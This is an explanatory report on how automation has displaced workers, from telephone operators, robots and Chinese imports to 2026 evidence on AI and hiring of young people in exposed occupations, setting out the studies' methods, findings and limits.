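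In January 1939, more than a thousand sharecroppers and their families, many of them just evicted, camped beside two highways in south-eastern Missouri until the authorities removed them.

Hunger lasted much longer. In the 1960s many Mississippi counties stopped handing out free surplus food and switched to food stamps, the forerunner of SNAP. Households then had to buy the stamps, so families with no cash income could not get them. Senators who toured the Delta in 1967, more than 30 years after the first evictions, met children who did not have enough to eat. About five million Black Southerners moved north and west between 1940 and 1970, and many earned far more there. But segregation confined them to crowded districts where landlords could charge high rents.

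### Telephone operators

Operators, usually young women, connected early telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In the 1920s the American telephone industry employed over 300,000 people. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, report that operators once made up more than half the workforce of AT&T, the dominant company. Inventors had developed automatic switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began adopting it only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish. Operators' work was tied to almost everything else the company did, and the machines paid for themselves only in larger markets.

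The slow rollout lets researchers measure the effects. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used company archives and thousands of newspaper articles to date the switch to dial telephones in nearly 3,000 cities, 332 of which had switched at least one exchange by 1940. They focused on cities of up to 100,000 people, where the company usually converted everyone at once. They compared the change in young women's employment after the switch with the change over the same period in similar-sized cities that had not switched. Employment, marriage and school enrolment had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand, so the later differences probably came from the switch.

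When telephone exchanges automated, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. The job accounted for only about 2% of this group's employment at any one time, but turnover was high, so automation may have eliminated a first job for as many as 10% to 15% of some cohorts.

Feigenbaum and Gross traced women who were already operators from one census to the next, using family trees from a genealogy website because many had married and changed their names. They compared these women with other working women of the same age, race, marital status and neighbourhood. By the second census, ten years later, operators in cities that had switched to dial were less likely to be working, especially if they were older, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. The average effect is limited because many women in both groups left paid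 work as they aged, so the losses fell on those who would otherwise have stayed.

Younger women did better. In the cities that switched, later cohorts were as likely to have a job as earlier ones. More of them became typists and secretaries, for about the same pay as switchboard operators, and others took lower-paid work serving food. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not previously employed secretaries. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as new work appearing because workers were available (reinstatement, in the task model). But in cities dominated by manufacturing and in places where the Great Depression had weakened demand, job losses seem to have outweighed the new work.

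The study provides less evidence about rent and food. It tracks employment and occupations at ten-year intervals, so a woman who spent two years out of work and moved back in with her parents would look the same in the data as one who found a new job the next day.

### The argument from historical recovery

For whole economies, these cases mostly support the argument, often made by people optimistic about AI, that technology has never caused lasting unemployment. Acemoglu and Johnson find no mass unemployment in Britain's early Industrial Revolution. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, then changed his mind in 1821, probably because of what was happening to the weavers. He was right to worry about them, but British workers as a whole later gained, with real wages more than doubling between 1840 and 1900.

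However, unemployment is a poor measure of what displaced workers lost. A weaver earning only 6 shillings a week in 1830 would not count as unemployed, nor would an operator who gave up looking for work. A sharecropper who moved to Chicago would drop out of Mississippi's figures.

These losses are also hard to see in averages because the displaced group is often small and new workers keep arriving. Suppose a town has 1,000 working women, 20 of them operators, and half of the operators never work again after the exchange becomes automatic. Total employment falls by 1% and recovers as soon as ten school-leavers find office jobs, even though the ten former operators are still out of work. Wage gains can also come late in a displaced worker's life. A weaver who was 25 in 1806 would have been 59 in 1840, when, by Allen's dating, wages began to grow faster.

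Past recoveries also depended on work the new machines could not do. An automatic exchange connected calls but could not type a letter, so offices could hire the young women it would have displaced. AI might take over some of the new tasks as well as the old ones. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that recovery depended on politics too. British wages caught up after railways and heavy industry had created new kinds of work, and as workers gained the vote and stronger trade unions. In their view, higher productivity does not automatically create new work or give workers bargaining power.

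The labor market may absorb AI more easily than it absorbed these earlier machines. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that many current technologies will so abruptly eliminate a job as common as telephone operator. AI may also raise productivity far more than automatic exchanges did, which would leave customers and firms with more money to spend on other work. Past recoveries can't settle the question, because there have been only a few comparable episodes and none involved a technology that could do so many kinds of work.

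A similar recovery in wages might affect household budgets differently today. When food took nearly three-quarters of the budget, cheap imported grain could raise living standards a great deal. Americans now spend less on food than on shelter, so cheaper food would help less and rents would matter more. Displaced workers can also now claim unemployment insurance and food aid, which makes hunger like that of 1826 much less likely. But unemployment insurance usually lasts for months, and the weavers' trade took decades to disappear.

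## Regional and individual records from the era of robots and import competition

Economists can use census samples, tax returns and payroll records to trace recent job losses in far more detail than historians can trace those of the weavers. Most of this research covers the spread of industrial robots and a surge of cheap manufactured goods from China, both of which hit factory towns after 1990. The imports removed many of the same kinds of jobs as the robots, though they were not a form of automation. The surge levelled off around 2010, so economists have also been able to follow the affected places for about a decade afterwards.

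### How regional comparisons work

Most studies define an industrial robot as a machine that runs without an operator and that a firm can reprogram for different tasks, such as welding, painting or packing. This definition excludes looms and cranes. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) report in *Robots and Jobs* that the number of robots in the United States and western Europe quadrupled between 1993 and 2007. The increase in the United States was about one robot per thousand workers. The car industry has 38% of all robots.

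Figures on robots come from surveys of the companies that supply them, and they cover countries and industries, not towns. To estimate how many robots each town received, researchers combine these figures with older records of where each industry's workers were:

Predicted robots per thousand workers = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of local jobs × the robots it added per thousand workers)

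If carmakers added 20 robots per thousand workers and no other industry bought any, a town with 10% of its jobs in car plants would get 2 robots per thousand workers, and a town with 1% would get 0.2. Economists call this the town's exposure to robots, which is different from an occupation's exposure to AI. They compare how employment and pay changed in the two towns.

That comparison alone would not show that robots caused the difference. American carmakers might have bought robots because of bad labour relations or booming sales, and either could affect jobs directly. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted American adoption from adoption in the same industries in European countries where robots had spread earlier. A labour dispute in Detroit would not lead a factory in Denmark or Italy to buy robots, so adoption common to both continents probably reflects improvements in the robots.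 The method would still fail if something else had affected the same industries in all these countries at the same time.

Acemoglu and Restrepo checked for this in several ways, using data on 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most residents both live and work. Between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread, employment and wages followed similar trends in the zones that later got many robots and those that got few. The results also held when they left out Detroit and when they accounted for Chinese imports. The car industry is the main concern because its location explains 67% of the variation in predicted robots, but robots in other industries had effects of about the same size.

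### American jobs and wages

One more robot per thousand workers lowered a commuting zone's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its hourly wages by 0.77%, compared with other zones. The fall in employment equals about six jobs per robot. Some of the lost jobs were in construction, shops and personal services, probably because people who lose factory wages spend less locally.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for the whole country, which are the ones usually quoted, are smaller, at 0.2 percentage points for employment and 0.42% for wages. Robots make cars cheaper and raise shareholders' incomes everywhere, which can create jobs even in towns that have no robots. A comparison between towns does not capture gains that all of them share. Suppose robots eliminate 60 jobs in one of two towns, while cheaper goods create 20 jobs in each. The first town has a net loss of 40 jobs and the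 second gains 20. The comparison shows a gap of 60 jobs, although the two towns together lost only 20.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the shared gains with a model of trade between regions. It assumes, among other things, that robots cut costs by about 30% and that each one does the work of three people. Under these assumptions, each robot removed about 3.3 jobs nationally. The country added about 120,000 robots over the period, so the total loss would be roughly 400,000 jobs, or about 0.3% of American employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution about these national figures than about the local ones.

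The losses were largest for machinists, assemblers, welders and other manual workers doing routine tasks. Men lost more jobs than women. Men's losses were mainly in factories, while women's were mostly outside manufacturing. Even people with master's degrees or doctorates did not gain. Wages fell most clearly for the lowest-paid third of workers, who are the least likely to have savings to cover rent.

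When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the end of their study period from 2007 to 2014, the effect on employment was about 40% smaller and the effect on wages about 40% larger. They suggest that wages in the affected places kept falling after 2007 while some of the lost jobs came back. If so, the loss of income shifted over time from a few households without a wage to many households with slightly lower wages.

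These results apply to robots, not to technology in general. Places whose industries invested heavily in computers or other machinery did not lose jobs or pay, and if anything did slightly better. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the difference to robots taking over tasks from people, while most other equipment helps people do their tasks. AI can do both, so scaling up the robot estimates is not enough to predict its effects.

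### Different results in Germany and Japan

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to 402 German districts between 1994 and 2014 and found no effect on total employment. Each robot removed about 1.7 factory jobs, but other industries added about two. Most of the new jobs were in firms that sell services such as computing, cleaning and security to other businesses.

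Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022), in *Robots and Employment*, studied Japan from 1978 to 2017 and found that robots increased employment. Japan adopted robots so early that no other country could serve as a guide, so they used robot prices instead. Welding robots fell in price much more than assembly robots did, which gave carmakers a stronger reason to buy robots than electronics firms had. A 1% fall in the robot prices an industry faced raised its use of robots by 1.54% and its employment by 0.44%. Adachi and colleagues also ran a regional comparison, which can stand beside the other two:

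| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | United States | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs | −1.7% | about 0 | +1.9% |
| Employment rate (percentage points) | −0.39 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Factory jobs | fell | −0.5% | +5.9% |
| Other jobs | fell | +0.7%, imprecise | +0.8%, imprecise |

The German total is more reliable than its two parts. Neither the loss of factory jobs nor the gain in service jobs is clearly different from zero on the stricter of the two measures of uncertainty that Dauth and colleagues report, but the total is precise enough to rule out a loss as large as the American one.

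The differences may arise partly because robots, by cutting costs, raised firms' sales more in some places than in others. Adachi and colleagues found that Japanese industries facing cheaper robots lowered their prices and sold more, mainly to Japanese customers, and so needed more workers despite the robots. In Germany the gains in service jobs came from robots in the car industry, which exports heavily. Germany also builds many robots. It had 7.6 robots per thousand workers, compared with 1.6 in the United States, according to figures from Dauth's team that Equitable Growth republished. Jobs making robots do not explain the Japanese result, though, because it hardly changed when Adachi and colleagues left those jobs out.

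Labour laws and unions may also matter. German firms find dismissals expensive, and the loss of factory jobs was greatest in districts where unions were weak. Workers already in a plant when robots arrived became more likely to stay with their employer, often in a better-paid role. Firms cut jobs by hiring fewer young people, and those they didn't hire started work in services or went to university. In Japan, long-term contracts and unions organised by company may have made workers less afraid of robots. Nobody has tested these explanations across the three countries, which also differ in many other ways.

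Part of the contrast between Japan and the United States depends on whether researchers measured the number of jobs or the employment rate. In Japan, places with more robots gained people almost as fast as they gained jobs, so the employment rate barely moved. *Robot, Employment, and Population* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2019), an earlier paper on more advanced robots, reports that population grew faster than employment, so the employment rate fell, as it did in the United States, even though more people had jobs.

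In Japan, one more robot per thousand workers also cut the average worker's hours by about 2%, which roughly cancels the 1.9% rise in the number of workers. Firms seem to have spread about the same amount of work over more people, at higher hourly pay. A household can usually still pay its rent if everyone works slightly less, but often can't if one person stops working altogether.

### Why fewer people moved in

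Economists have long expected workers to leave places that lose jobs, which would limit the harm to them and to the workers who stay. Faber, Sarto and Tabellini (2022) tested this in *Local Shocks and Internal Migration* by comparing the effects of robots and Chinese imports in the 722 commuting zones between 1990 and 2015. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the growth of the working-age population by 0.78 percentage points a decade, when the average zone grew by 9.3%. Chinese imports had no clear effect on population.

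Places with many robots lost population relative to other places because fewer people moved in. Faber and colleagues counted moves from address changes on tax returns and found that each robot reduced arrivals by almost four working-age people. They found no rise in departures. These data exclude people who do not file tax returns, including many with very low incomes, so the evidence is weaker for the poorest households.

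Chinese imports reduced factory employment much more than robots did. A zone with one standard deviation more import competition lost 5.4% of its factory jobs per decade, while a zone with one standard deviation more robots lost 1.4%. But robots also reduced employment outside manufacturing, including in shops, construction and professional services, while imports did not. Educated people hold many of those service jobs, and they move more readily. For each 1% of employment lost to robots, the number of people with at least some college education fell by 0.60%, and the number without any fell by 0.27%.

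Faber and colleagues think the effects of robots and import competition may have spread differently because the two saved firms different amounts. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the same reasoning when they argue that so-so technologies, which save firms little, create little new work to offset the jobs lost. In Faber and colleagues' model, plausible differences in savings are enough to explain why only robots reduced migration.

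Economists still disagree about the migration results. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates of the effect of robots on population were inconsistent, which Faber and colleagues attribute to less complete population data and less flexible statistical controls. Other economists have found that Chinese imports changed local populations, but Faber and colleagues say this result disappears once they allow for other trends in the same places.

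If Faber and colleagues are right, newcomers would have taken some of the six jobs that each robot removed, so no local household lost a wage when those jobs failed to appear. Most residents who did lose a wage stayed, although work had become scarcer even outside the factories. House prices in these places fell too, but these residents still had to pay for housing and food there.

### How long the effects of Chinese imports lasted

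China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 3% in 1991 to about 18% in 2015. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) that the American places most affected still had lower employment and incomes in 2019, nine years after the surge levelled off. Over the whole period, import competition cut the share of people in factory jobs by 1.54 percentage points. About 86% of that loss appeared as a lower overall employment rate, so other industries absorbed very little of it.

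Government payments replaced only a small part of the lost income. Most of the increase in payments came through Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve older and disabled people, rather than through trade adjustment assistance, the programme for workers displaced by imports.

The effects of other local shocks have lasted as long. Employment rates in coal-mining areas were still low more than 25 years after the industry began to decline in 1980, and the places hit hardest by the 2007–2009 recession had lower employment ten years after it ended. Places with few college graduates and a narrow range of industries recovered most slowly from Chinese import competition. AI may affect places with more varied economies, since almost every city has office work. That variety could help displaced workers find other jobs, unless other local offices are also automating.

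Autor, Dorn and Hanson later obtained earnings records for individual workers, which let them distinguish how workers recovered from how places did. As they report in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (2025), new jobs outside manufacturing had fully replaced the lost factory jobs by 2013. After that, employment grew faster in the affected places than elsewhere, but their populations grew even faster, so the employment rate stayed low. About two-thirds of overall job growth was in the lowest-paid third of work, much of it in shops, restaurants, clinics and schools.

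The new jobs went mostly to women, immigrants, US-born Hispanic workers, and young people who had still been children in 2000, and few went to the original factory workers. Similarly, the people who found new office work after telephone exchanges became automatic were mainly younger women. Relatively few factory workers changed industry, and they became less likely to move away than similar workers elsewhere. Most stayed in manufacturing until they retired, with slower pay growth, while others stopped working altogether. Workers who had been in the best-paid third nationally had almost caught up by 2019, but employment fell sharply among those in the lowest third.

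### Disputes over the size of the import effects

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, collected the main criticisms of this research in *You Autor Know* (2025), several of which concern measurement. The original studies count the full value of goods from China, even when some of the parts were American. Jakubik and Stolzenburg counted only the value added abroad. This reduces their estimate of the jobs gap from 1,477 to 762 for two commuting zones that each started with 20,000 factory workers and differed by a standard deviation in import competition. The original study's estimate implies a gap of 1,677. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel made different corrections and found an effect 55% smaller than the original. A reanalysis by Chaisemartin and Lei was too imprecise to show whether the effect was negative.

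Other critics accept the loss of factory jobs but dispute the loss of jobs overall. Bloom and colleagues found that, within the same commuting zones, job gains outside manufacturing more than made up for the losses in it, and Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They attribute the gains to imported components and equipment, which lowered many American firms' costs. The 2025 study by Autor and colleagues partly supports this view, since it also finds that the number of jobs recovered, though years later.

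AEI also objects to national totals of a million or more lost jobs. Economists calculated these totals by multiplying the local effect by the national rise in imports, a method that ignores any benefit all places shared. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons measure only relative losses and that the United States as a whole gained from trade with China. Even without Chinese imports, factories might have lost the same work to Vietnam or to robots.

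The criticisms of the original estimate's size are serious, and the true loss of factory jobs may be about half as large. The problem with national totals applies equally to estimates of jobs lost to robots, which is why Acemoglu and Restrepo needed a model. But these corrections don't show that the displaced workers recovered. Even if a town gains a clinic job for every factory job it loses, the clinic jobs may not go to the former factory workers.

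### Earnings after a mass layoff

Economists measure what job loss costs a worker by following individuals from one job to the next. The best-known study is *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), which Autor and colleagues credit with showing that mass layoffs lower earnings for years. It used Pennsylvania payroll records from 1974 to 1986. It compared people who had worked for one employer for at least six years and then left a firm whose workforce had shrunk by at least 30% with similar long-serving workers who kept their jobs.

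The displaced workers' earnings began to fall about three years before they left, then dropped sharply. Five or six years later, they were still about 25% lower than they would otherwise have been. In the earlier example household, the higher earner made $3,000 a month. A 25% loss would reduce that to $2,250, bringing the household's income to $4,050 against spending of $4,100. The household would go from saving $700 a month to falling $50 short, even after the worker had found another job.

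People who lose their jobs in a recession lose much more in earnings. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used Social Security records to compare men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs with similar men who did not. The laid-off men had worked for at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees. Over the next 20 years, they lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if they were laid off when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. For someone who earned $36,000 a year, that is about $50,000 and $100,000. If AI displaced many people at once, their losses could be closer to the larger figure.

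The choice of comparison group probably makes some of these losses look too large. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan compared displaced workers with people who kept the same job throughout, but some of the displaced would have quit or fallen ill even if their firm had prospered. Studying long-serving workers also raises the average loss, because someone with ten years at a firm often has skills and seniority that other employers will not pay for, and so has more to lose than someone who has been there six months. The results therefore provide little evidence about temporary staff, people who change jobs often, or recent graduates.

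### How much technology adds to the loss

Those studies cover layoffs of every kind. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, estimated how much of the fall in earnings is due to technology. They used online job advertisements to measure how much employers' requests for computer and software skills had increased in each occupation. They then compared workers displaced from occupations that had changed a lot with those displaced from occupations that had changed little.

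Braxton and Taska attribute 45% of the average fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. Workers who lacked the new skills required in their old occupation could not return to it, so they moved to one that still used their skills but paid less. The 45% is a share of the fall in earnings, not of the job losses, which had many causes. The displaced-worker survey that Braxton and Taska used covers people who lost a job within the previous three years, so it gives less information about how long the earnings loss from technological change lasts.

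An AI tool could lower the pay of someone it did not displace. If a bookkeeper's employer goes bankrupt for unrelated reasons, and other firms now want bookkeepers who can supervise AI software, the bookkeeper may have to accept lower-paid work.

### Workers at firms that automate

A firm carrying out a mass layoff is usually in trouble, while a firm that automates may be growing. *Automatic Reaction* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2019) uses data on Dutch companies from 2000 to 2016 to find years when a company's spending on automation jumped. It follows people who had already worked at the company for at least three years and compares them with similar workers at companies that automated later.

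Over the next five years, the average worker lost about a tenth of one year's earnings. Almost all of the loss came from days without work, since daily pay hardly changed for those who had a job. Older workers were especially likely to leave, as Dauth and colleagues also note. Dutch benefits replaced only part of the lost wages.

For a worker earning $3,000 a month, a loss of a tenth of a year's earnings is $3,600, or $60 a month over five years. That is far less than the $750 a month implied by the Pennsylvania study, but the Pennsylvania average covers only workers who left, while the Dutch average covers everyone who was at the firm, including those who stayed and lost nothing. If one worker in twelve lost $750 a month and the other eleven lost nothing, the average loss would be about $60.

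German earnings records show the same split. Dauth and colleagues found that robots hardly changed the average earnings of manufacturing workers. But workers who stayed at their original plant earned more than they otherwise would have, and those who had to change plants or leave manufacturing earned substantially less. The two groups had been similar beforehand, so education was a poor predictor of who would lose earnings.

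A study of automating firms can also miss job losses at their competitors. A company that automates may take customers from one that does not, whose workers then lose their jobs without the study counting those losses as effects of automation. Regional studies include those workers if they live in the same area. Regional studies also count young people who cannot find a first job, whom earnings studies leave out because they have no previous wage to compare with.

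## What employment data show about AI so far

American employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The unemployment rate still fell, to 4.0%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that it fell because people left the labour force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one), which shrank by 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year. Average hourly pay rose 3.0% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, so an hour's work bought about 0.7% less than before. The example household with two earners lost about $32 a month in buying power.

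U.S. payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, a tiny change in a country with about 166 million people in work, but hiring was already slow. Employers had added an average of 67,000 jobs a month over the previous year, and 6.9 million people were unemployed, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026).

Unemployment can stay low while people lose opportunities, partly because of how the government defines it. With few exceptions, it counts only people who have no job, are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks. A graduate who takes a few shifts in a café counts as employed, and one who stops looking, or starts a master's degree because they can't find a job, counts as outside the labour force. The labour force shrank by 1 million. If all those people had instead stayed in it and looked for work, the unemployment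 rate would have been about 4.6%. That is an upper limit, since many people leave the labour force to retire.

Unemployment also stays low when employers hire less without laying anyone off. Suppose 15 of a company's 100 employees leave each year and it hires 15 replacements. If workers become nervous about changing jobs, only eight may leave, and the company needs only eight replacements. It still has 100 employees and has laid nobody off, but it has hired seven fewer people. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union described the country as stuck in this "low hire, low fire" state.

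Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics read the same figures as "awesomely strong", arguing that most people who want a job already have one. But employers normally have to raise pay faster when workers are that scarce, and Long pointed out that pay growth was the lowest in over five years.

These totals cannot show what AI contributed. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) mentions high interest rates and inflation as possible reasons for the weak hiring. AI investment also creates jobs, and Rainey credits it with helping manufacturers add 13,000 in November. To look for AI's effect, economists compare occupations it can affect with those it mostly cannot.

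### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed the same group of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They divided occupations into fifths by exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible each task is to automation by language models.

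The data show no sign of job losses across the economy. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if these jobs had grown as fast as the rest. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

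The table applies the figures to 100 workers aged 22 to 25, 57 of whom started in the more exposed occupations. The figures do not mean that 19% of young people in these occupations lost their jobs.

| Jobs held by workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026 if exposed jobs had kept pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 57 | 51 | 63 |
| Less exposed occupations | 43 | 47 | 47 |
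| All occupations | 100 | 98 | 110 |

Total employment in this age group fell by only about 2%. The shortfall of 12 jobs assumes that less exposed occupations would have grown by 10% anyway. But some young people probably took jobs in shops or warehouses because no office would hire them. Each of them lowers employment in exposed occupations and raises it in less exposed ones, so the comparison counts them twice. The comparison between a town with robots and one without has the same flaw.

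The gap comes mainly from hiring. Since 2022, workers of all ages have become less likely to start or leave a job. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones. Mass layoffs would have produced the opposite pattern. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. German firms that installed robots also cut jobs mostly by hiring fewer young people.

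Base pay has changed by about the same amount in jobs more and less exposed to AI, although the data omit bonuses, overtime and shares. Employers seem to have hired fewer young workers rather than paying all of them a little less. Young workers who found jobs earn about what they would have earned anyway, but those who were not hired have no wages, and usually no unemployment insurance, to pay rent from.

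Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to distinguish occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to it from those where they mostly work on tasks with it. Employment of 22 to 25 year olds was about 10% lower for each standard deviation increase in handing tasks over, and this association shrank steadily with age. Collaborative use had no clear association with young people's employment and was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. One possible reason is that AI can most easily replace textbook knowledge, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, while experienced staff know things that nobody has written down.

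### Other explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Their largest reservation is that the gap may reflect education, because exposed occupations employ many more graduates. In the least exposed fifth, no occupation has a graduate share above 35%. In their sample starting in 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference drops to 9 points, which is only weakly distinguishable from zero. In their sample starting in 2021, the same comparison reduces the difference from 19 points to 6, which could easily be due to chance.

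School closures during the pandemic may have left recent graduates with weaker skills, which would explain this drop. The larger figure would then overstate AI's effect because it includes the effect of weaker education. Alternatively, AI may be replacing the work that graduates do, so that adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. Young people's employment also fell in the exposed occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, so poor preparation at college can't be the whole explanation.

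Employment trends in exposed occupations also differed from those in other occupations before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, as office work continued through the lockdowns, and has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier gain. The boom had ended by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, but the decline continued for more than three years afterwards, so a return to normal does not fully explain it.

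Interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released, so they could also explain the 18-point gap. Adjusting for how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates leaves the gap almost unchanged, though the adjustment uses estimates from before 2020 and may work poorly for office jobs. Remote work is harder to rule out. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring became much weaker once they accounted for working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as possible with ADP's data and still found a link, so the result seems to depend on the data used.

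A hiring slowdown may also hurt young people in these occupations, whatever its cause. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule*, note that similar relative declines appeared around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, long before generative AI.

The last doubt is that ADP's clients may not represent the country, because the sample has too many large firms and exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, and the survey figure is not clearly different from zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, attributes part of the discrepancy to a recent change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. They also say their estimates have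 become more sensitive to the choice of method when they adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring.

Government employment records, as well as ADP's data, show a decline. Meng and Chen report that a study of these records by Tucker found a 12.4% relative fall in employment of 22 to 24 year olds in exposed industries by the second quarter of 2025, of which monetary policy might explain up to a quarter. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that researchers have found less hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and the United Kingdom. The decline is fairly well established, but its size is not. AI probably contributed, because the losses are greatest where people hand work over to it, but nobody has separated its effect from that of other causes.

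### Studies that find no effect

To test whether AI is changing the whole labour market, the Budget Lab at Yale's first report, from 2025, examined how the share of workers in each occupation changed over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were removing jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the most vulnerable occupations should have fallen. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the result as broad stability.

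The Budget Lab's June 2026 analysis reached a similar conclusion. The researchers found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. The mix of occupations has shifted slightly faster since AI arrived than it did in the early years of computers and the internet, but the overall pattern is similar. The researchers think AI has so far changed what people do at work more than it has eliminated jobs.

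Danish researchers can link surveys about AI to official registers of who works where. Employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI has declined in Denmark too, but Meng and Chen report that Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found the decline was not concentrated in workplaces that encourage their staff to use AI. If AI were the main cause, those workplaces should have cut back on young people the most. This finding seriously challenges the AI explanation but does not rule it out. A firm that discourages chatbots may still hire fewer juniors because its managers expect AI to do the work soon, or because competitors that use AI have taken its customers.

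### How much loss these results could hide

A study can find no effect because there is none or because its data are too imprecise to detect one. Meng and Chen examined how large a loss the American studies that found none could have missed. In the surveys they use, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI from late 2024 to mid-2026. These workers said it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours, or a little over a third of an hour for each hour of use.

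Their benchmark is a case they call full conversion, in which employers turn all the saved time into fewer jobs. In simplified form, the calculation is:

Fall in employment (%) = q × share of working hours spent using AI (%)

If AI has no effect on jobs, q is zero. Under full conversion, q equals the time saved per hour of AI use, which was 0.36 in the period the Budget Lab studied. In an occupation where people use AI for 10% of their hours, full conversion would eliminate 3.6% of the jobs.

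Meng and Chen then re-estimated two published comparisons with data from the government's monthly household survey. Their version of the Budget Lab's comparison is compatible with any q up to 0.39. Their version of the other, based on earlier work by Chandar, is compatible with any q up to 0.45, where full conversion would be 0.35. Neither comparison rules out the possibility that all the time saved became lost employment. For scale, 2.2% of the 166 million employed people is about 3.6 million jobs.

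This doesn't mean the jobs have gone, since the best estimates in both comparisons are slight job gains in exposed occupations, and the margins of error also include much larger gains. The calculation assumes that all occupations respond to AI in the same way and that measured exposure tracks the hours people actually spend using it. Meng and Chen disclose that they made several choices after seeing the results. The Budget Lab bound is so close to the benchmark that somewhat better data could exclude full conversion.

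Outcomes worse than full conversion are possible, because a survey of workers misses AI that answers customers or processes invoices with no employee involved. Those uses may replace people most completely.

The Danish registers are more precise. By Meng and Chen's rough conversion, they are consistent with job losses equivalent to at most about a third of the time saved. That figure is based on the share of young people in each workplace and assumes that older workers lost no jobs. If a firm cut young and older staff in the same proportion, the share would not change and the estimate would miss those losses.

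The payroll findings and the null results can both be right. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, so even a shortfall of 12 jobs per 100 workers in that group amounts to about 1% of all jobs. In Meng and Chen's version of the Budget Lab comparison, the change in employment in exposed occupations relative to others could have been anywhere from a 5% fall to a rise of more than 7%. A loss that matters to new entrants can therefore be too small to appear in such data.

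### The estimate of missing white-collar jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, which the Burning Glass Institute wrote with RAISE US and published in November 2026, estimates that the United States is missing 1.5 million white-collar jobs across workers of all ages. According to Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*, the researchers extended the growth path of white-collar employment from 2005 to 2019 up to the present. That path would have led to about 33.4 million jobs, compared with the actual total of about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers conclude that the shortfall comes from employers hiring too few workers rather than from layoffs.

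Of the estimated shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs, 700,000 is a counted fall in employment, and the rest depends on assuming that the earlier growth trend would have continued. The shortfall is about 4.5% of the expected total. There would be no shortfall if expected growth after 2019 were about 0.65 percentage points a year lower than before, for reasons unrelated to AI. A shrinking labour force could easily account for some of that slowdown. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of a huge pandemic-era hiring spree, both of which hit office employers. The estimate is best read as the size of the shortfall to be explained, and AI may have caused part of it.

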